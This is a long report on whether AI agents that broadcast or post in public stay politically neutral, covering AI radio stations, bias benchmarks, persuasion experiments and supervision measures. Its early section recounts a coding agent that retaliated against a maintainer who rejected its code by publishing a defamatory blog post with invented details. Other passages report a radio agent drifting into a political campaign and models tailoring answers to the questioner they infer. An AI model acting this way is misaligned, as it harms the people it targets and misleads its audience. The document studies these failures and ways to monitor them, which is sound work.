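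These results are compatible if a persona file mainly affects how an agent speaks and how readily it argues, and has less influence on which side it takes. A request for a "radio personality" would then make opinions more likely without determining which ones. A specific enough instruction can have a much larger effect, as the lines behind Grok's antisemitic posts did in July 2025.

### The coding agent that attacked a volunteer

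In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project wants a human involved in every contribution. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI agents. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the post used the language of oppression and justice and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent advised readers to "Fight back".

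This was a public campaign about who deserves equal treatment, though not party politics, and no person had asked for it if the operator's account is true. The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. According to the operator's statement, reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, hadn't read the post before it went up, and usually responded to news of comments with "you respond, dont ask me".

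The operator also released the agent's persona file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The file was otherwise quite ordinary. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and it included an instruction not to be an asshole.

The omissions from MJ Rathbun's file may matter as much as the additions. The default OpenClaw file, which Wilson and colleagues reproduce, includes instructions to be careful with anything public and to ask when in doubt before acting externally. MJ Rathbun's file has neither instruction. It prohibits being an asshole and leaking private information, then adds, "Everything else is fair game."

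It's unclear who wrote the combative lines. The file included an invitation for the agent to update it. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared, but suspected they dated from the agent's time on Moltbook. If the agent added them, its earlier output had become part of its instructions. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote some of the lines and the agent added others. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted with minimal involvement from the operator, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI.

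The case is weak evidence about the model's role. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator switched between several models, and nobody has established which one wrote the post. The persona file can explain why the agent didn't accept the rejection, but it doesn't mention discrimination or prejudice. That framing probably came from the model's training, perhaps influenced by what the agent had read.

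### An agent's own earlier words

Four answered questions were enough to shift the newer models in Bianchi and colleagues' tests. An agent that keeps its old broadcasts in its context window gives itself many more examples. Recent broadcasts about immigration enforcement make another on the same subject more likely. The next web search does too, because the agent will tend to look for developments in the story it has been covering.

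A simple calculation shows how much this loop could matter. Suppose an agent raises a subject in 2% of its segments when nothing in its context mentions it, and the chance increases with the share of recent segments on that subject. The chance for the next segment is then

0.02 + *b* × (recent share),

where *b* measures how strongly the agent follows its own example. In the long run, the share settles at 0.02 / (1 − *b*). With *b* at 0.5, the subject takes up 4% of the segments. With *b* at 0.95, it takes up 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an agent with only a slight interest in a subject can end up talking about it all day.

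Experiments confirm that what a model reads during a long session can change its political answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models 51 political questions, gave them up to 80,000 words by or about conservative or progressive figures, and asked again. In another condition, the models found their own material through web research. The researchers also gave the models tasks where their choice of tool or action implied a political position.

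| Model | Answers changed after assigned reading | Answers changed after own research | Actions changed after own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 23.6% |

The condition in which models did their own research is the closest to a radio agent's work. Research changed the models' stated opinions less than assigned reading did, but it changed their actions more than their opinions. That is a concern for anyone who monitors an agent only by asking for its views. GPT-5's stated opinions hardly changed after research, and GPT's radio station similarly stayed calm, but the station was running a different model.

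*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) examines what happens when models reread their own words rather than other people's. The researchers gave groups of ten agents positions on subsidies for electric cars and surveyed them over 20 rounds. In the control condition, agents saw their own recent opinions but heard nothing from each other. The agents running on GPT-4.1 moved further apart, with the standard deviation of their positions rising from 0.47 to 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The agents running on Claude Opus 5 moved closer together, and their standard deviation fell to 0.14.

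The same loop had opposite effects on two models, but the loop may not have been the only cause, because a model with a strong usual answer could drift back to it whatever it had said before. When the researchers gave the agents firmly committed personas, every agent in the five models tested stayed on its own side for all 20 rounds. Once these agents could hear each other, 40% of those on Claude Opus 5 changed sides, while the groups on GPT-4.1 stayed divided. No group that started out neutral became polarised on its own, which suggests that these loops maintain or strengthen a position more easily than they create one. The tests covered only two economic issues, with three to five repeats each, and 20 surveys are far fewer steps than a winter of broadcasting.

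Being left alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce a grievance. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which agents had a memory and their own feedback but no task. Each model showed its own pattern of behaviour, and the agents often turned to questions about themselves, but none expressed unhappiness about its limited tools or interrupted existence. Claude's DJ objected to its conditions after being put to work around the clock and broadcasting about unions and strikes. This is some evidence that the job and the accumulated broadcasts led to the complaint, though the models and run lengths also differed.

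### Why the four stations support both explanations

Andon's comparison looks like a test of the models, because a shared prompt can't by itself explain why one station campaigned and another told gentle stories. The killing of Renee Good in Minneapolis started the campaign, and GPT's agent covered it too. Gizmodo's *An Experiment Put LLMs in Charge of Radio Stations* reports that GPT's agent talked about the killing in several broadcasts but never named Good or gave details of the case.

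But the agents had the same set-up only at the start. By 8 January, each had built up about a month of its own habits, playlists and commentary, and Claude's agent was already reporting political news. The agent's choice of story looks accidental, but its campaign outlasted the articles that started it, which suggests that the agent's own output kept the campaign going.

Both explanations can be true at once, because the effect of the model can depend on the set-up, and the reverse. In the calculation above, suppose one model has a *b* of 0.95 and another has a *b* of 0.5. If the harness keeps everything the agents write, the first model ends up spending 40% of its segments on the subject and the second 4%. If the harness clears their context often enough, both stay near 2%. An operator who compared the two models under the first harness would attribute the difference to the model, and an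 operator who compared the two harnesses using the first model would attribute it to the context. Both would be right, and no fixed percentage of the politics would come from the model.

Claude's station most likely became political because Haiku 4.5's training made it ready to take up a cause of this kind, the request for a personality allowed it to, the day's news supplied the cause, and its own broadcasts kept it on that subject. The evidence for this feedback loop is stronger than the evidence for a political lean in the model, because Gemini's station also got stuck, on corporate jargon, which a political lean would not explain.

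### An experiment with mirrored news

Separating these causes would take many runs of each model, all with Andon's prompt and software. The first big story would be a killing by officers in half the runs and a killing of officers in the other half, with the same number of deaths and as much dispute about what happened. Within each group, half the runs would keep their context as usual, and the software would regularly clear it in the rest to interrupt the loop.

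The stories should be invented, since newer models may have read about Minneapolis in training, and the agents should search a closed archive so they don't discover that the events never happened. Clearing the context has to include the agent's notes, schedule and purchased songs, because a playlist full of protest music could restart the campaign. People who don't know which run they are reading should then judge what share of the spoken segments takes a side.

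| Main cause | After a killing by officers | After a killing of officers | When the software clears the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left-leaning model | Campaigns against the officers | Little campaigning | Starts again if the story is still in the news |
| A model that takes up any victim's cause | Campaigns against the officers | Campaigns in support of the officers | Starts again if the story is still in the news |
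| The agent's own output | Long campaigns in some runs | Long campaigns in some runs | Campaigns end quickly |

A model that habitually opposes authority would give the same results on these two stories as a left-leaning one. A third story that makes conservatives angry at the government, such as one about a killing by a man whom the authorities had failed to deport, would help to distinguish the two kinds of model.

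With four models, two stories, two ways of handling context and ten runs of each combination, the experiment needs 160 runs. That is enough to detect a very large difference between two models, but not to tell whether clearing the context helps one story's runs more than the other's within a single model. If around half the runs turned political, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 60 percentage points either way. Forty runs of each combination would halve the margin but bring the total to 640 runs. Each run wouldn't have to take five weeks, since the software could skip the music and move the date forward as soon as an agent finished a segment.

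As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The conservative and progressive texts used by Geng and colleagues come closest to the mirrored news, and Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues repeated their runs across several models. Neither group let an agent choose its own subjects on air for weeks. Wilson and colleagues did leave agents running in public, but they changed one part of the set-up at a time and list testing the combinations as future work.

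## Whether neutrality can be measured

The mirrored-news experiment would produce thousands of broadcasts, and somebody would have to score their politics. Tests of political balance often give different results for the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, scores 90% on one and 38% on another. Both scores can be right, because the tests measure different things, but neither measures how often an agent running on GPT-5.5 would bring up politics unprompted.

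### Questionnaires and the imagined questioner

The simplest test is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people and see which side its answers resemble. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz; 25 questions from a Pew Research Center quiz; and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. Pew's data show how Democrats and Republicans answered the surveys, so the researchers could check which party a model's answers were closer to.

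All six models leaned left on both quizzes and the survey. The researchers then repeated the quizzes and the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, adding a sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same. The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

| Who the models were told was asking | Share of the 500 questions on which a model answered more like Democrats |
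|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the default |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. A newspaper that ran the default test would call all six models left-wing, but it would call them all right-wing if its reporter first mentioned being a Republican. A single score is therefore unsafe to rely on, because it describes how a model answers one kind of person, and the tester may not know which kind the model has inferred.

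Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely questioner, and 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, 75% of the time the models picked the one that Democrats prefer. So the default score may partly reflect sycophancy towards a tester the model assumes is liberal.

The models probably don't lean left mainly to please academics. The researchers also introduced the questioner as a student, a retiree and an ordinary American. The student made no difference, and the other two moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as the conservative Republican did. If the models were mainly trying to please academics, a retiree filling in a mailed survey should have had a much larger effect.

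The preamble is also ambiguous, since a model could read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers reply that the models leaning furthest left at the start moved furthest right, which they think looks more like pleasing an audience than following an instruction. The correlation between starting score and shift was 0.80, but with only six models that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The shift is also calculated from the starting score, which tends to produce a correlation by itself.

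The reported shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left when measured by how far the answers moved, but about three times when measured by the share of questions. Part of the difference arises because a model that already answers like Democrats on three quarters of the questions can't move much further left.

The choice of questions also affects the score. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones in the Political Compass Test, so a model that tends to agree with any statement will score further right than it should.

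A radio agent has no questioner, so neither the default score nor the conservative one obviously applies to it. Its persona file and its listeners' messages may suggest an audience instead. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for short commentaries on invented news items, a task closer to a DJ's. They found that models that shifted easily toward a user's stated opinion did not necessarily shift toward a user's political identity. Giving five of the models a political persona in the system prompt changed their starting positions but had little effect on how far a user could move them. An operator who writes a new persona would therefore need to retest the agent, both alone and in conversation with listeners from each party.

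### OpenAI's graded answers

OpenAI grades full responses because multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of how a model writes. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. On immigration, the angry liberal question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the angry conservative one asks why it doesn't use the military against an invasion. GPT-5 grades each answer for OpenAI's five kinds of bias and scores it from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

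OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, and the GPT-5 models did about 30% better than their predecessors. It's hard to say whether 0.1 is a lot, because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate perfect behaviour scored above zero.

Comparing versions of a question is more informative. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but became moderately biased on angry ones. Angry liberal prompts had the larger effect, whereas in Törnberg and Schimmel's test the conservative questioner did. These results may be compatible, because an angry question states an opinion, while "As a conservative Republican" states an identity, and Fu and colleagues found that models can respond to the two quite differently.

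OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations and estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. But that percentage covers all responses, and most aren't about politics. If 5.75% of conversations are political, as Anthropic found for Claude's US users in October, 0.01% of all responses would be about one in 575 political ones. The rate would also change with the news. On Election Day, when Anthropic saw the political share reach about 10%, the rate could have nearly doubled without any change in the model.

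OpenAI's test grades each answer separately, which is the bigger problem for a broadcaster. An agent could cover only one party's scandals and still score well, as long as its account of each one was fair.

### Anthropic's prompt pairs

Anthropic's paired-prompt test compares the answers to two prompts. The version published in November 2025 has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. An AI grader scores each pair for even-handedness and also records refusals and how often answers acknowledge the opposing view.

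| Model | Even-handedness, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The conditions weren't equal. The Claude models, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the test, which could have biased the results. It gave higher scores to two competitors than to either Claude model, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers. Anthropic also had other models regrade some of the pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of them. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

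Much of that 92% agreement could be expected by chance, because the six models passed about 90% of pairs on average. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 92% is a little more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

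Graders can also agree and all be wrong. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tested three AI judges, from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, on a text intended to be balanced. On a scale from −100 (fully right-wing) to +100 (fully left-wing), their scores averaged 15.5 and hardly differed. Either all three judges rate balanced text as slightly left-wing or the text wasn't balanced, and adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't settle which.

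Scores on Anthropic's test have since risen almost to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 in September, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from treating the two sides more equally when asked for funny political stories or asked to persuade the user. A Claude model still did the grading.

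In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, describes a small independent check. A judge from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 new pairs of mirrored prompts. These results are consistent with 99%, but even a perfect 36 would also be consistent with a true rate of 90%. The site found stronger evidence of unequal treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

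The test is little help in ranking good models once they all score above 95%. A model that scores 99% fails roughly 13 of the 1,350 pairs, and one that scores 98.3% fails about 23. The September model was already out of date by 11 November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Tone and helpfulness

Two answers can be equally long and helpful and still favour one side. The Center for AI Safety, a US research group, asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. The model wrote a ten-point case against Christianity, blaming the religion and its authorities for the harms it listed. When asked about Islam, it first refused to write "a blanket attack", then blamed particular governments, laws and extremist movements.

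*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such differences called Polarized Contrastive Pairs. It has 50 pairs of left-wing and right-wing subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. In separate requests, the model has to argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, with five wordings of each request. That makes 1,000 pairs of answers, which AI judges score in two ways.

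For *Sentiment Consistency*, a judge reads both answers together and looks for 38 techniques that can slant a text without stating an opinion, such as hedging the facts that help one side while stating the other side's facts flatly. The judge rates the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For *Helpfulness Consistency*, a judge reads each answer separately and rates it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Each score is the average over the whole test, as a percentage.

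A model can game either score on its own. If it answers everything with the same cautious overview, the two answers in each pair will match in tone, but neither will be much help. If it does whatever the prompt asks without restraint, both answers will be helpful but full of slanted language. Phan and colleagues expect the second kind of model to score badly on sentiment, but it may not, because two equally vicious attacks match in tone.

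"Helpfulness Consistency" is a misleading name, because it measures average helpfulness. If the three ratings count as 0%, 50% and 100%, a model that always fully helps the left and never helps the right scores 50%, the same as a model that partly helps everyone.

The table shows both scores and the results Phan and colleagues got when they ran Anthropic's prompt pairs on most of the same models.

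| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
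| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

GPT-5.5 passes 90% of Anthropic's pairs because it usually does comparable work for both sides. It scores 38% on Sentiment Consistency because its wording, caveats and assignment of blame often differ between the two sides. GPT-5.5 was also the judge for these scores, but Phan and colleagues report that the tested models ranked in the same order when other leading models were the judges.

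The two tests can also rank two models differently. Grok 4.3 does slightly better than the untrained Qwen3-14B on sentiment and much better on helpfulness, but it passes only 53% of Anthropic's pairs, while Qwen passes 82%.

Which side a model prefers is a separate question from whether it helps both sides equally. Phan and colleagues also had models choose between US policy proposals and placed them on a scale with American politicians, including Joe Biden (−9.4) and Donald Trump (+9.7). GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, near Biden, although it usually helps both sides equally. Grok 4.3 was the closest of the models to the centre, at +3.0, but had the worst score for even-handedness. An operator who picked a model for its centrist opinions could therefore get one that treats the two parties' requests very differently.

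This depends on the pairs being fair comparisons. One pair matches Empathy with Logic, and another the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. If one member of a pair has done worse things, an accurate model should be harsher about that one and will lose points for it. Phan and colleagues count false balance among their 38 techniques, but the judge has to decide when balance is false, and people disagree along party lines about when it is.

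### Training a model to score well

A system prompt seems to raise one kind of consistency while lowering the other. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions about politics that Anthropic uses on its own website, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average barely changed, and the prompt mostly made the model more cautious.

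Their alternative, Political Consistency Training, rewards a model for both at once. It uses two kinds of training prompts. On the first kind, a judge rates the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 5, and a higher rating gets more reward.

On the second kind, the judge compares the answer with two prepared answers to the same prompt, one slanted left and one slanted right. It gives a balance rating *b* from 1 (like the left-wing one) to 5 (like the right-wing one), and a helpfulness rating *h* from 0 to 2. The reward is

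*B*(*b*) × *H*(*h*),

where *B* is highest at *b* = 3, halfway between the two prepared answers, and *H* is zero for a broken answer, small for fence-sitting and large for real help. The multiplication matters because an empty answer is perfectly balanced. If the training added the two parts together, the model could earn a steady reward by writing nothing useful. With multiplication, it earns nothing unless the answer also helps.

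The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 500 prompts of each kind. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than the scores of any of the much larger commercial models. It also improved on Anthropic's pairs, which weren't part of the training. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 during testing, so the gains can't come only from learning what one judge rates highly.

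A score of 61.5% is still far from consistent. If the ratings again count as 0%, 50% and 100%, the judge found some bias in 39% to 77% of the pairs. "Balanced" here also means halfway between two texts that Gemini wrote. If Gemini's left-wing examples are milder than its right-wing ones, the halfway point is too far to the right, and training will push the model toward it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having people write the examples.

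Nobody has tested whether the effect lasts through weeks of broadcasting. The training used single prompts with single answers, which the researchers list as a limitation, whereas an agent on air mostly continues its own text.

### Asking people from both parties

The direct way to find out whether people in both parties consider a model fair is to ask them. Khetan and Khetan cite a 2025 Stanford study by Westwood and colleagues, which surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and found a significant left-leaning bias in nearly all of the 24 models it covered. This finding, based on people's judgments of the models, agrees with the questionnaire results.

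Human raters disagree for reasons that are part of what the test is meant to measure, whereas AI judges perhaps agree with each other too easily. Suppose Republicans place a news bulletin 40 points left of centre and Democrats place it 10 points left. The average rating would be 25 points left on a panel with equal numbers from each party, but 20 on one with twice as many Democrats, even though the bulletin is the same. A study should therefore publish the two parties' ratings separately.

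People can also mistake an unwelcome fact for bias. One remedy, borrowed from X's Community Notes, is to count a bulletin as fair only if raters from both sides call it fair. A bulletin that fails this test might be slanted, or it might be accurate about something one side doesn't want to hear, so someone would still have to check the facts.

### Two agents with the same score

Every test so far begins with a request, so a perfect score on 1,350 prompt pairs wouldn't have shown whether Claude's DJ would bring up immigration enforcement, which nobody had asked it about.

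Two hypothetical radio agents run on the same model but have different persona files and broadcast histories. A tester who sends the prompt pairs to the model gets a score of 95% for both. On air, each agent speaks 400 times a day between songs. Agent A makes one unsolicited political remark a day, and Agent B makes 300.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on prompt pairs | 95% | 95% |
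| Unprompted political remarks per day | 1 | 300 |
| Share of those favouring the left | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those favouring the right | 20% | 20% |
| Surplus of left-wing remarks after eight weeks | About 34 | 10,080 |

In ten consecutive remarks, Agent A has a 2.5% chance of saying anything political, while Agent B makes seven or eight political remarks on average. Most people would call A a music station that occasionally lapses into politics and B a political campaign.

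Sending the prompts to the agents themselves, with their persona files and histories, would be better than testing the bare model and might well separate the two, but it would still measure only how they answer requests. Grading a sample of their political remarks for slant wouldn't separate them, because both sets of remarks lean left to the same extent.

### What a test for agents would record

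A useful test would let an agent run for weeks and score what it publishes. It would count the agent's published statements, how many of them are both political and unprompted, and how many of those favour the left and how many the right.

| Measure | Calculation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | *u* / *n* | 0.25% | 75% |
| Direction | (*l* − *r*) / *u* | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overall slant | (*l* − *r*) / *n* | 0.15% | 45% |

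The overall slant is the rate multiplied by the direction. Publishing only that number would be a mistake, because an agent that talks politics all day and attacks both parties equally would score zero, even though its operator may not want a station like that.

The choice of stories needs its own measure. Suppose an agent's searches return 40 stories in a month that embarrass Republicans and 40 that embarrass Democrats, and it airs 20 of the first group and 5 of the second. It is four times as likely to air a story that embarrasses Republicans as one that embarrasses Democrats, yet every bulletin could give both sides' accounts and pass a test of even-handedness. The agent also writes its own searches, so its search terms may already have favored some stories over others. A tester would have to record the search terms too, or give every agent the same list of headlines.

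A test of neutrality should report each week separately, because an average can hide change over time. An agent that talks politics in 2% of its remarks in the first week and 40% in the fifth could have the same average as one that stays at about 20% throughout, but the first is probably in a loop and may get worse. The test should also record what the agent does, because Geng and colleagues found that a model's actions can drift further than its stated opinions. For a radio agent, the relevant actions include buying songs and directing listeners to campaign groups.

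Rare events are hard to count accurately. If an AI grader wrongly marks 1% of ordinary remarks as political, it will produce about four false alarms a day for Agent A, compared with one real case, so Agent A will appear five times as political as it is. To correct this, people would have to check everything the grader flagged. That is easy for Agent A's five remarks a day but a lot of work for 300, so for Agent B they could check a random sample instead.

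The test also has to run long enough. Claude's station took up its cause after about a month, so it would have passed a one-week trial. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each week of getting stuck on a political cause. A one-week test would miss the problem nine times out of ten, and a tester would need 29 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Running 29 copies for one week each would work equally well only if the risk is the same every week. If an agent needs a month of its own broadcasts in its context window before it gets stuck, all 29 copies would pass.

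### The nearest tests in 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a benchmark that measures how often agents raise politics unprompted. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldPOLL, the benchmark closest to public posting, which is built from 4,600 posts on X by politicians in 23 countries. A model replies to each post, quotes it with a comment, and answers five multiple-choice questions about whether it agrees. Another model then classifies the reply and the comment as supporting the post, opposing it or neither.

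Most of the nine models tested favoured posts by US Democrats over those by Republicans. The models also treated Russia's government and opposition very differently. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, consistently supported 4% of the ruling party's posts and 42% of the opposition's.

Often, though, a model had no consistent position. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, gave multiple-choice answers, a reply and a comment that all agreed in only 714 of 2,000 cases (36%). An agent's answers to a questionnaire may therefore not reliably predict what it posts. However, some of the disagreement comes from vague posts and cautious replies, and Gemma is much smaller than the models that run most commercial agents.

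PoliticsBench tests longer exchanges. Khetan and Khetan put eight models through 20 role-played disputes, such as a fight over a union at work, in which pressure to take a side builds over four stages. The models' commitment to a position rose from 3.1 out of 5 for a direct question to 4.5 during the role-play, but their position on the left–right scale shifted by less than one point out of 200 on average between the first stage and the last. This suggests that pressure makes a model more willing to state the politics it already has. Four stages are few compared with a month on air, and the scenarios, not the models, bring up politics.

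Averages can also mislead here, because an agent that is neutral on average could still be partisan on any particular day. Grok's mean score in PoliticsBench was −7.8, closer to the centre than any other model's, but its scores varied far more between scenarios than most models' did.

Developers have started to test longer tasks too, but mainly for misuse. In July, Anthropic introduced an election integrity test that runs over several turns of conversation, on which Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failing or borderline responses than Opus 4.8. In a test of influence campaigns for Anthropic's September release, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough to reach the company's second tier of concern about manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the campaign's targets were simulated and the test had become too easy.

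Osman and colleagues plan to apply their method to posts that AI systems have already published on social media. This would measure which way the agents' posts lean politically. With their full posting histories, it could also measure how often the agents post about politics and how their posts change over time. Andon Labs could try the same with its radio stations sooner, since it already has the recordings, the logged reasoning and most of a year of broadcasts.

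## How an agent that speaks in public should be supervised

A weekly test can show an operator that an agent has started campaigning, but only after the public has heard it. Whether it's worth paying someone to step in earlier depends partly on how easily an agent can change people's minds. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people talked with AI models instructed to persuade them. These experiments didn't test radio broadcasts or streams of posts.

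### What a conversation with a persuasive AI does

Two large studies appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 UK adults. Each talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, for an average of nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation. Those who talked to GPT-4.5 ended up agreeing with it about 10.5 percentage points more than a control group. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained a month later.

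The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It worked 27% better than telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, says in a release on AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

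In the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 people took part in the US presidential experiment. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Effects in the four contests were larger than researchers usually find for political advertising, and about a third of the shift lasted more than a month.

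AI models can also out-persuade skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and had an average of eight hours of paid preparation. The advantage came mostly from the volume of text the models produced. A model's reply averaged 294 words and started to appear in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

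### From a conversation to a broadcast

The closest the *Science* study comes to a broadcast is a condition in which participants only read a 200-word persuasive message. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive, which implies that the message alone moved people by about seven points. A radio monologue would probably do much less, because the participants were paid to read the message and gave their opinion soon afterwards, whereas someone with the radio on may not be listening at all. Radio also removes the models' speed advantage, since reading a 294-word reply aloud takes about two minutes.

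The audience for Claude's station was tiny as well. It drew 11,200 listening hours in the 54 days after the public launch, an average of about nine listeners at any moment. In January the station had almost no listeners, so its campaign against immigration enforcement can hardly have changed anyone's mind.

Grok is a bigger concern because its replies are part of a conversation that other people read. The experiments apply most directly to campaign bots that text voters. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that these bots hold personalised conversations with thousands of people at once and record what each voter wants.

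### Nine measures and three failures

The table compares nine editorial measures by whether they would have caught three of the failures. Nobody has tested the measures on these cases, so the entries are judgements based on what is known about each one.

| Measure | Claude's radio station, 2026 | Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Political propaganda on Moltbook, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each statement | Yes | Yes, but replies would be too slow | Only where the owner didn't want it |
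| A delay before publication | Only if someone checks during it | Only if someone checks during it | Only if someone checks during it |
| Topic limits in the system prompt | Possibly | No | Only if the owner adds them |
| A second model reviews drafts | Probably | Probably | Much of it, if the platform runs the check |
| Alerts when vocabulary jumps | Yes, after the first broadcasts | Yes, after the first posts | Rarely |
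| Clearing old context | It might have ended the campaign sooner | No | Probably not |
| Labelling the speaker as AI | No | No | No |
| Public logs | Only after broadcast | Only after publication | Only after publication |
| A named person who can stop the agent | Yes, if that person was paying attention | Yes, but only after the first posts | Only where the owner didn't want it |

### A person before publication

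A person can approve each statement if the harness holds every draft in a queue until someone releases it for publication. Radio Tel Aviv works roughly this way. Shimabukuro describes its AI host, Odelia, which presents a two-hour show on weekdays. Google's Gemini drafts the scripts, a person edits them, and other software produces the voice. By the project's own account, Odelia went six months without missing a show.

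One editor can supervise ten hours of radio a week. A station that talks around the clock would need someone on duty 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, unless the agent wrote its scripts a day ahead. Writing ahead works for remarks about record producers but not for news. It isn't an option for Grok, because people tag it to get a quick answer.

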